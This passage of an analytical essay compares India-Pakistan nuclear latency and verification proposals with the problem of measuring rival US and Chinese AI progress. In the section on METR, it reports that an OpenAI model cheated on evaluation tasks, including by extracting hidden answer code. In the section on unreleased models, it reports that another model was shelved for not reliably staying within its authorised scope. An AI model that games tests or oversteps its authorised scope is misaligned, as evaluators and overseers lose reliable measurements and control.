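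Scholars usually explain this kind of violence with the stability–instability paradox. If both sides think a conventional conflict is unlikely to become nuclear, they have less to fear from starting a small one. In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, Kapur (2005) argues instead that Pakistan could risk limited attacks because a full-scale war was quite likely to become nuclear. India would probably have won a purely conventional war, so without the danger of nuclear escalation it could have retaliated as hard as it liked.

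In the earlier inequality, the paradox depends on a low r for a small attack, and Kapur's argument depends on a high r for an invasion. Both conditions can hold at once, but the two theories have different policy implications. According to the paradox, reducing the danger of nuclear escalation makes small conflicts more likely. If Kapur is right, reducing that danger would weaken the protection from invasion that Pakistan relied on when it started them.

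The usual reply is that the uprising had local causes. Ganguly traces it to the decay of Kashmir's political institutions while literacy, higher education and the mass media were drawing more Kashmiris into politics. Chari and colleagues found no evidence that the bomb contributed to the initial revolt. One of them had written in the 1980s, in a book on the Pakistani army, that a nuclear umbrella might let a bold Pakistani government seize Kashmir while India was in disarray. Indian strategists later quoted the passage as proof that the nuclear programme had encouraged Pakistan's offensive there. They left out the next sentence, in which he noted Pakistani analysts' fear that India could do the same to a weak Pakistan.

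Kapur's argument is compatible with the revolt having local causes, because he takes the revolt as given and explains why Pakistan supported it. Chari and colleagues also leave open whether the nuclear capability gave Pakistani leaders the confidence to expand the conflict.

Pakistan's earlier behaviour is a more serious problem for his argument. It sent infiltrators into Kashmir in 1965 and began helping the Sikh rebels in Punjab in the 1980s, both before it could have built a bomb. Pakistani leaders evidently did not need nuclear protection to support an insurgency in India. The protection may still have persuaded them to give more help in Kashmir, or to give it for longer. Minutes of a meeting in 1989 or 1990 where they discussed how much support was safe would be much better evidence than interviews given years later.

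Kapur's argument needs less evidence than Hagerty's because it requires only that Pakistani leaders believed India was deterred, and several of them have said so. For Hagerty to be right, Indian leaders must actually have been deterred, which most of the Indians involved deny. Latent nuclear capability may therefore have encouraged Pakistan to take risks without doing much to restrain India. That would have been worse than if it had deterred both sides or had no effect.

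### How little two peaceful crises prove

Carranza noted that optimists took the peaceful outcomes of the 1987 and 1990 crises as evidence that deterrence worked, since India and Pakistan had fought several wars before they had nuclear capabilities. He thought this belief was dangerous because it made reversing the two programmes seem less urgent.

Peace is some evidence for deterrence, because it is more likely if deterrence works. Bayes' rule shows how much. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an observer is undecided and gives a 50 percent probability to the claim that latent capability deters effectively. If the claim is true, a crisis ends without war with probability 0.98; if it is false, with probability 0.85. After one peaceful crisis the observer's belief should be

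(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.54

If the next crisis is independent of the first and also ends peacefully, the belief rises to about 57 percent. At this rate, reaching 90 percent would take sixteen peaceful crises in a row. A war in the first crisis would have cut the belief from 50 percent to 12 percent.

Peace is such weak evidence here because most crises would have ended peacefully anyway. The table shows how the result changes with that assumption.

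| Chance of peace without effective deterrence | Belief after one peaceful crisis | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.85 | 54% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 79% |

The two peaceful outcomes are therefore strong evidence only to someone who already thinks there was about an even chance of war without the bomb. The American estimate for 1990, a 10 to 20 percent chance of war, is close to the middle row. But that estimate is of the risk with both nuclear programmes in place, and the risk might have been higher without them.

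Kapur's history suggests that the risk of war might not have been much higher without latent nuclear capability. He dates the long peace between India and Pakistan from the early 1970s, so it had lasted more than a decade before Pakistan could have built a bomb. Pakistan's defeat in 1971, which made it cautious, explains those years better than nuclear weapons do. Still, a mostly quiet decade is only limited evidence of how a serious crisis would have ended.

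### Studies of many countries

Two crises are weak evidence, so political scientists have looked for a pattern among all countries with a latent nuclear capability. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) tested whether other states target these countries less often than countries without the capability, as deterrence would predict, or more often. Their results supported the deterrence hypothesis.

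Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used a different research design and reached a different conclusion. They counted a state as latent if it had facilities for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and tested whether latency was related to a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They found no significant relationship between latency and being the target of a violent dispute. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and expected latent capability to do Iran more harm than good.

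Neither result fits India and Pakistan well. A country can have an enrichment plant for years before it has enough uranium for a bomb. Pakistan was in that position in the early 1980s, when India studied an attack on Kahuta, and Mehta and Whitlark's conclusion describes those years quite accurately. By 1990 Pakistan had gone much further and may have had finished cores, so the average effect of owning a plant is a poor guide to what its capability could do. Mehta and Whitlark also mention research holding that a state needs at least a deliverable nuclear device to deter a military challenge. If that is right, the most important fact about Pakistan in both crises is that Indian officials doubted it had such a device.

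Researchers usually define a militarized dispute to include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. By that definition, Brasstacks and the Kashmir crisis would both count against deterrence in such studies, even though neither became a war. Hagerty's claim is about the later decision by two governments already in a crisis not to fight. India and Pakistan also differ from most countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants, which do not border a rival that has its own nuclear programme and has fought them three times.

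Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, studied pairs of states, which is closer to the Indian and Pakistani case. When a pair moved from nuclear instability to nuclear stability, the probability of a militarized dispute rose by 950 percent. The result held after controls for other influences. It supports the stability–instability paradox and counts against Kapur's view that instability is what permits small conflicts, at least as a general rule. But India and Pakistan in 1990 had no tested, secure forces for retaliation, so they were hardly an example of nuclear stability. If a few unassembled weapons emboldened Pakistan, it was an exception to the pattern.

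Fuhrmann returned to the subject in *Influence without Arms* (2024). In its theoretical chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, he takes a position between those who think latent capability is useless and those who think it is as good as an arsenal. He describes three ways an unarmed state might deter a rival. It can threaten to build the bomb if provoked ("proliferation"), threaten to finish one during a war and use it then ("delayed attack"), or leave the rival unsure whether a bomb already exists ("doubt").

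These distinctions fit the two countries better than the statistical averages do. V. P. Singh used the threat of proliferation in April 1990, when he told parliament that India would have to match any Pakistani deployment. Pakistan could have threatened a delayed attack if its cores and triggers were a few hours from assembly. General Beg relied on doubt, but the Indian officials it was meant to deter were mostly confident that Pakistan had no weapon it could deliver.

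## The verified version that was proposed, and why both countries tested in 1998

In 1987 and 1990 each government had to guess what the other had assembled. In 1993 George Perkovich proposed replacing some of this guesswork with verified promises not to assemble or deploy nuclear weapons. Both countries would keep the necessary materials and knowledge so they could build a bomb if a nuclear-armed enemy threatened them. He set out the scheme in detail in his 1995 chapter.

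### The alternatives in 1993

Most nonproliferation specialists wanted both countries to join the NPT and give up their weapons programmes. Perkovich agreed that this would be the best outcome but thought it unachievable. Many Indians saw refusing the treaty as proof that their country was equal to the great powers, and many Pakistanis saw the bomb as their last protection against India.

Other specialists, including General Arif, wanted the world to accept the two countries as nuclear powers and help them build small, safe, centrally controlled arsenals. Perkovich thought such arsenals would not stay small, because each deployment would create pressure for another. He expected an arsenal with submarines to take up a large part of India's defence budget, then about $8 billion a year. He also feared their effect on politics. The BJP already campaigned for assembling and deploying weapons,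 and General Beg had boasted about Pakistan's bomb in July 1993, just after the country's president announced his resignation.

| | NPT membership | Open arsenals | Perkovich's regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each country keeps | Civilian nuclear plants only | Finished weapons | Materials, parts and knowledge |
| What inspectors check | All nuclear material and facilities | Nothing, unless the two agree limits | That nobody assembles or deploys weapons |
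| Main weakness | India refuses to join | An arms race | Hidden cores and fast assembly |

### What inspectors could establish

Perkovich wanted to start with missiles and aircraft. Missiles are large, and so are the sites where engineers build and test them. He thought changes to aircraft were also visible, so a few inspections would give each side high confidence that the other had deployed nothing.

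He was probably too confident about verifying aircraft. The changes needed to carry a nuclear bomb are largely to wiring and software, and American agencies could not agree on whether Pakistan had made them to F-16s that the United States had supplied. If Pakistan planned to drop a bomb from a transport plane, inspectors might have even less to find.

The next step was to agree how far each country could go in preparing a weapon. Perkovich proposed starting with the lists of nuclear sites exchanged under the 1988 agreement, then adding descriptions of the work done at each site, and then moving on to mutual inspections. Both countries would also stop producing material for bombs. He wrote that Pakistan had already frozen enrichment and would make the freeze formal if India did the same. India wanted the United States, Russia and China to stop first. He suggested that the United States win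 India over by supplying fuel for the Tarapur power plant in return for a verified halt.

But a halt in production would not account for the material each country already had, and he admitted that no inspection could rule out a hidden core. He answered that NPT inspectors would face the same problem, with worse consequences if they failed. A country that hid one bomb from a disarmed neighbour would have a monopoly, whereas under his regime the neighbour could still build its own. That is a good answer for peacetime, but in a crisis, when both sides might be racing to assemble weapons, a cheater's head start of a few hours could be decisive.

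Fast assembly would also make verification difficult. If Pakistan could assemble a bomb in three hours, as Burrows and Windrem claimed, an inspection that found no assembled bombs would give India almost no assurance that Pakistan still had none a month later.

More intrusive inspections would give more reassurance, but they would also help a possible attacker locate targets. If inspectors' reports raised the attacker's chance of destroying each site from 0.7 to 0.9 in the earlier example of two cores and two triggers at four sites, the chance that a usable pair survived would fall from 0.26 to (1 − 0.9²)², or about 0.04. Perkovich's regime would avoid much of this risk if inspectors visited only factories and airfields, but then they would not see the cores. Ghoshal notes the same conflict in arms control generally, since warheads stored apart from their missiles are harder to count.

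Perkovich answered the worry about cheating by arguing that two countries hostile enough to cheat would not have reached such an agreement. Events in 1999 count against this. That February the two prime ministers signed a declaration of good intentions in Lahore. According to Sood, Pakistan's army had begun preparing its incursion at Kargil before the winter, so it was already planning to seize Indian-held territory when its prime minister signed the declaration.

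### China, conventional weakness and the comfort of denial

Any agreement limited to India and Pakistan left out China, which was why India had rejected Pakistan's proposals for a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Carranza observes that Pakistan could make these proposals without giving anything up because it knew India would refuse. Perkovich replied that China was content with the status quo in South Asia, and that India had not worked out how missiles aimed at China would make it safer. He quoted General Sundarji, who rated the Chinese nuclear threat as only "medium" and thought India could almost certainly destroy a few Chinese cities in return. But Sundarji said this would hold "after India deploys Agni", the long-range missile India was developing, and Perkovich wanted to ban ballistic missiles from the region. He hoped China would move any missiles out of its southwest in exchange, but India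 could not ensure that it would.

Perkovich suggested that both countries promise not to use nuclear weapons first. India offered Pakistan a no-first-use treaty after the 1998 tests, but Pakistan declined because it relied on the bomb to make up for its weaker conventional forces. Giving up missiles would also have hurt Pakistan more than India. Carranza thinks Pakistan's shortage of suitable airfields almost compelled it to put its weapons on missiles.

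Leaders in both countries could also doubt that a formal regime would benefit them. Hilary Synnott, a British diplomat, describes the "existential deterrent" of the years before the tests as an option that gave some military security without high risks. A formal regime would have added inspectors and a public argument at home. Perkovich thought both governments could take the necessary steps discreetly, without renouncing anything they had claimed to possess. They may have been able to dismantle parts discreetly, but it is hard to see how they could have kept foreign inspections quiet.

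In his June 1998 article "Dangerous Optimism", Carranza objected to relying on unassembled weapons, partly because he feared that doubt about a rival's readiness could lead a government to use its own weapons early in a war. Yet in 1999 he recommended a verified regime much like Perkovich's, with no assembly, no deployment and no finished cores, as a first step towards disarmament, so he objected mainly to the unverified version. He wanted the two governments to sign once they trusted each other, although inspections are most useful before that trust exists.

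### The closing door

Perkovich had expected a global ban on nuclear tests to strengthen his proposed regime, and he described both countries as "unequivocally committed" to joining one. The negotiations had the opposite effect in India. In May 1995 the members of the NPT extended it indefinitely, so the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers no longer had an end date. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which negotiators completed the following year, could not enter into force until India and 43 other named countries ratified it. Carranza cites the political scientist Mohammed Ayoob, who reports that some Indian strategists saw this clause as a way to make India sign quickly as a country without nuclear weapons.

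*No Surprise*, a commentary on the website of the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, says the nuclear club seemed to be closing to new members. India's scientists had especially good reason to hurry, because the test ban treaty would prevent them from ever testing a better design. C. Christine Fair, an American specialist on South Asia, writes that they increasingly asked governments for permission to resume testing because of the shortcomings of the 1974 test.

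India came close to testing in late 1995, under Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao. American satellites photographed activity at Pokhran, the test site in Rajasthan, although documents published by Burr (2013) show that analysts found the pictures "as clear as mud". According to NDTV, American intelligence had warned the White House by 10 December. Washington and its allies then pressed India for weeks not to test and showed it some of the satellite images. By 24 January 1996 American officials had concluded that Rao would probably not go ahead. The National Security Archive attributes his retreat to this pressure. The scare also led Pakistani officials to review their policy and plan a response in case India tested.

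In 1996, Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the BJP ordered nuclear tests during his thirteen-day government and then withdrew the order, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Perkovich's history. In 1997 the scientists pressed Inder Gujral to test, but he did not.

### May 1998

The BJP returned to power in March 1998. Its manifesto had promised to reconsider nuclear policy and to use the option of bringing nuclear weapons into service, after India's first strategic defence review. Perkovich's history, as the review summarises it, found that "a handful" of party leaders decided to test soon after taking office, without holding the defence review or consulting other parties. Cohen (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons and Conflict in South Asia*, likewise wrote of "four or five men".

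India exploded its devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and this time the Americans did not anticipate the tests. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, credits Indian intelligence with deceiving its American counterpart. The images Washington had shown India in the winter of 1995–96 may have helped the Indians work out what to hide.

In April Pakistan had tested the Ghauri, a missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres. According to Carranza, this apparently triggered India's decision to test, though he notes that Gaurav Kampani disagreed. *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (Kampani 1998) attributes the tests to domestic politics and finds no compelling strategic reason for them. The Ghauri may have determined the timing or made the decision easier to defend, but it cannot explain why Vajpayee had ordered tests two years earlier.

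Ganguly (1999), in *Slouching toward Pokhran II*, gives the three most common explanations for India's tests as the desire for prestige, the BJP's nationalism and the momentum of the scientific bureaucracy. The CNDP commentary argues that the main motive was national security rather than prestige. Joeck (1999), in *Nuclear Developments in India and Pakistan*, gives most weight to the BJP, whose leaders disliked the caution of earlier governments and worried about China in the long term.

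Joeck's explanation fits the timing best. India had wanted status, feared China and employed impatient scientists for decades, and the test ban treaty had been finished for well over a year, but the government was new. Still, Rao, of the Congress party, had come close to testing in 1995, so the BJP was probably not the only party that could have tested.

Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. Its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, said that India's actions had led to "the collapse of existing deterrence". But India had been able to drop a nuclear bomb on Pakistan for about four years, so little had changed materially. Joeck thinks Pakistan tested largely for domestic political reasons. Carranza argues that it missed a chance to embarrass India by not testing and calling for regional disarmament. But Pakistan also had a military reason. Indian officials had doubted in 1990 that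 it had a usable bomb, and a successful test was the most convincing way to show that it did. Pakistan also announced that technicians were already fitting nuclear warheads to the Ghauri missile, but its foreign ministry denied this the next day.

### Was the arrangement bound to end?

Pessimists such as Peter Feaver had expected unassembled deterrence to break down in a crisis. There was no crisis in the spring of 1998, and according to the review of Perkovich's history, neither China nor Pakistan was threatening India. Unassembled deterrence had already survived two crises and the end of American aid to Pakistan, so the tests are poor evidence that it was militarily unstable.

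Restraint was politically fragile, however. India had signed nothing that prevented a test, so the scientists could ask again whenever a new prime minister took office. If, for illustration, each request had a one-in-five chance of approval, there would be about a two-in-three chance of a test within five requests. A policy of restraint can therefore fail eventually even if every government is more likely than not to continue it. The work also advanced between requests, without reversal, from the drop test of 1994 to the first missile warheads. Basrur, in *Nuclear India at the Crossroads*, calls this history of weaponization "leisurely, covert, and often hesitant".

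Outside events then gave India more reason not to wait. Carranza points out that India could have refused to sign the test ban and kept its recessed deterrent. India did this from 1996 until the tests, so the treaty did not force it to test. The best explanation is that latency left the decision to test permanently open, the treaty gave the scientists a deadline, and the BJP was willing to decide. The regime Perkovich proposed would have included a promise not to test. A BJP government could still have tested, but only by openly breaking an agreement, and Pakistan's inspectors might have noticed the preparations that American satellites missed.

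### Declared weapons, still in pieces

After the 1998 tests, India and Pakistan stopped denying that they had nuclear weapons, but they largely continued to keep the weapons' parts separate. Ghoshal reported in 2016 that India kept its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft, and that Pakistan and China reportedly did the same. India described its missile policy as "induction without deployment", meaning that the armed forces received missiles in peacetime but would deploy them only in war. In this respect, India was closer to Jasjit Singh's recessed deterrence after 1998 than before, because it now had an arsenal to hold back.

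Keeping warheads separate from missiles is becoming harder. A crew cannot fit warheads to missiles aboard a submarine on patrol, and India commissioned its second missile submarine in August 2024. Sood adds that India is developing sealed canisters for its mobile missiles to shorten deployment time. He estimates that each country has 160 to 180 warheads.

The tests did not end the fighting either. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied the heights near Kargil, much as the army had proposed to Benazir Bhutto ten years earlier. India drove them back, but kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Sharif flew to Washington for help, and President Clinton told him to withdraw the soldiers. The table is based on Sood's account of this conflict and later crises.

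| Year | What began it | What India did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani soldiers cross the line near Kargil | Retook the heights without crossing the line |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attack the Indian parliament | Mobilised for months but did not attack |
| 2008 | Gunmen kill 174 people in Mumbai | Relied on diplomatic pressure |
| 2016 | Militants kill 19 soldiers at Uri | Sent raiding parties across the line |
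| 2019 | A bomber kills 46 paramilitary troops at Pulwama | Bombed a camp at Balakot, outside Kashmir |
| 2025 | Gunmen kill 26 civilians near Pahalgam | Struck militant sites, then Pakistani air bases |

Sood thinks both governments have shown more nuclear restraint than outsiders usually assume. He writes that neither made nuclear threats in 2025, although reports of a planned meeting of Pakistan's nuclear command alarmed Washington. The fighting stopped on 10 May, after four days.

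These crises also cast doubt on K. Subrahmanyam's claim that unassembled weapons kept India from crossing the line in 1990. By 2025 Pakistan had a tested arsenal and a declared willingness to use it first, yet India struck much deeper than it had considered striking in 1990. India had since acquired precise long-range weapons that let it hit Pakistan without sending in an army. If a large, declared arsenal did not prevent those strikes, Pakistan's few doubtful devices were probably not the main reason India held back from attacking the training camps in 1990.

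## What rivals can see of each other's AI progress

In 1979 American officials could show Zia photographs of the enrichment plant at Kahuta, but they could not tell from them how soon Pakistan would have a bomb. The United States and China face a similar problem with artificial intelligence in late 2026. Each can find the other's largest data centres and test the models that the other's companies release, but it cannot measure those companies' unreleased systems or how fast they are improving. Ambiguous AI progress is capability that a rival knows is advancing but cannot measure or verify.

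Some of the work behind an AI model is physical. A company trains a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, called inference, requires similar chips. Both activities need buildings, electricity and cooling, which a rival can look for.

### What is visible from outside

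| Part of an AI programme | What a rival can observe | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Where the largest are, and their rough size | Small or disguised sites, and the work inside any site |
| Chips | How many factories make, and most of the owners | Who holds or rents the rest |
| Electricity | National supply and the heaviest users | How much of it runs AI |
| Released models | Test scores and behaviour | How well the tests measure ability |
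| Unreleased models | Whatever the company announces | Almost everything else |
| Training methods | Published papers | Unpublished improvements |
| Automated research | The company's own figures | Whether outsiders would get the same figures |
| Military use | Very little | Which models, for what, and how well they work |

The visible parts of a rival's AI progress can mislead. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake China's resources for capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although Americans worry about Chinese researchers going home.

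Chips are a better guide, although counting only those inside China would miss some that Chinese companies use. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing capacity to Chinese companies, a practice Washington recently restricted.

Training methods are much harder to observe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists progress in algorithms among the core difficulties of checking what a rival is doing. If a Chinese company discovered a method that needs half as many chips to train the same model, its 10,000 chips could do the work of 20,000, with no change visible from outside the building.

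The work inside the buildings has also shifted. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies. It puts the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw data, at 67 percent of their combined computing in early 2024 and 7 percent in late 2026. Over the same period, the share for later refinement rises from about 5 percent to 55 percent. An analyst who still judged progress by the size of the first stage would be measuring a small part of the work.

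### One model, three time horizons

Released models can be hard to measure, even though anyone with access can test them. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of software tasks (METR 2026).

METR reports a "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This was hard to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its usual setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

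| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is at least twenty-four times the lowest. The middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating also left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

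It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond others and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had also given METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without some of its usual restrictions. A foreign government would not have those scores or that access.

### 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games where it must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's newer model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

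The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this hardly matters, because at the maximum setting Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 98.6 percent with the other.

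OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model with the higher figure, 99.9 percent. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, then mistakenly compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a very large increase. OpenAI had already blamed the Standard harness for Sol's low scores in July, before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

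Which score an intelligence analyst should use depends on the purpose. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it tests every model under the same conditions. But OpenAI would use its own tools if it put Astra to work, so the higher score is a better guide to what OpenAI could do with the model. Neither score is much evidence of how Astra would perform on tasks unlike these games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general.

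### What companies hold back

Tests of a company's released models show the minimum its AI can do. The company may also have a stronger model it has not released, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A rival could learn from this report that a newer model existed, but not how much better it was.

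Mathematical results give outsiders firmer evidence because they can be checked. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. A Chinese mathematician can confirm that such a result is correct without access to the model, so the proofs are much stronger evidence than the company's word alone. The proofs do not show how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computing each proof took, or whether the model is as good at anything else. OpenAI also warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

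The evidence is weakest for the automation of AI research, which may matter most to a rival because it affects how fast everything else improves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, though the trend may well be real.

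AI companies also have their own motives for disclosing figures. An impressive figure can attract investors, and an alarming one can support a call for regulation. A foreign government has to treat such figures as cautiously as India had to treat Pakistan's hints about its nuclear capability.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are given in months. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best publicly released American models. It later judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had come out in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 came out the following June, so the gap was about six months.

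In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models, but only on tasks such as hacking. It compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which users reach only through the company's own service. The leading open models it named were both Chinese, but this is not quite a comparison of China with the United States.

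Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports a very different kind of estimate, which Bloomberg Intelligence based on scores on the LiveBench test.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with released American models | About 8 months |
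| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Anthropic's best score on LiveBench | 3 percent |

The figure in the last row looks much smaller, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) leads with it. It comes from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one test. A percentage on one test cannot be converted into months, and the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, gives a very different one. Tom's Hardware put the best Chinese model at 47 points on that index in late November and the best American one at 65, a difference of 28 percent.

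The estimates also differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that it had shrunk from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and then to 3 percent. AISI also found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. By late November, Tom's Hardware said the gap might be widening to as much as nine months, as Chinese firms lost access to rented chips and American companies made their models harder to copy.

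Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, makes the present gap harder to interpret. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from two American models. They have not proved it, and the developer did not respond to Axios. If they are right, GLM-5.2 is poor evidence of how fast its developer could advance alone, because distillation requires a better model to learn from.

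All the estimates in the table are for released models, so they could be distorted if American and Chinese companies wait different lengths of time before releasing their best models. If American companies waited four months longer, a measured gap of six months would mean a real gap of ten. If Chinese companies waited longer, the real gap would be smaller than the measured one. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to correct for this.

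American officials can examine a Chinese open-weight model directly, while Chinese officials can study a closed American model only through its answers. CAISI has orders to assess adversaries' systems as well as American ones. This better access does not seem to have reassured many people in Washington. Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while commentators still describe China as catching up or about to win. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Pakistani officials likewise overestimated India's programme in 1990.

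### Satellites and missing chips

A state can look for hidden data centres without its rival's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be for the usual methods to miss it. It measures size in H100s, widely used AI chips made by Nvidia.

A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one study that used satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. With so few small sites, the exact size limit for detection is uncertain, and intelligence agencies may do better.

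Electricity records fail in much the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses also use that much power.

Chip counts help reveal computing capacity that satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It found the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, but it searched only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were as powerful as H100s, they would fill a hundred sites of the size at which satellite detection starts to become difficult.

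Such sites may not exist, since a million chips could also be sitting in small companies and universities. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the larger end would be difficult to conceal. As training methods improve, smaller sites will be enough for dangerous work and harder to find.

### Spies, evaluators and inspectors

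None of these methods shows what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to find out, which the table lists alongside satellites and chip counts.

| Method | What it could establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | The location of sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or concealed sites |
| Chip counts | Who owns most of the chips | What the owners use them for |
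| Security features built into chips | A record of each chip's work | The verifier has to trust the chip's makers |
| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Checking it needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | The loyalty of the people involved |
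| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| Espionage | Potentially anything, including unreleased models | Results are uncertain and hard to show to others |

Espionage is the only method in the table that could reveal an unreleased model or a secret training technique without the rival's consent. A government that learned something this way might be unable to use it publicly without exposing its source. American officials were similarly guarded about the missing Pakistani division during Brasstacks.

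An independent evaluator could test a model with its owner's consent, but METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that present arrangements fall far short of what a rival would need. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. A Chinese official would have reason to discount the report, just as Indian officials had reason to discount the American certificates for Pakistan.

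Scher and Thiergart consider how two governments might test each other's AI models. Inspectors would need to be sure they had the real model and not a weaker substitute, and neither side would want to reveal its secrets. Some Nvidia chips have secure areas that can be restricted to running code both sides have approved. This would help with both problems, though existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Even then, the tests might not measure what the governments cared about, as METR found when working with a cooperative company.

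Inspectors could already count chips and install cameras at declared sites, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Most of the other methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey would need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until that research has made substantial progress. Inspections could also help a saboteur find targets, a risk that Perkovich's proposal shared.

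### What a power meter can tell

Recent experiments have focused on the narrower task of detecting whether a known site is training a model when its owner has declared only inference. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle.

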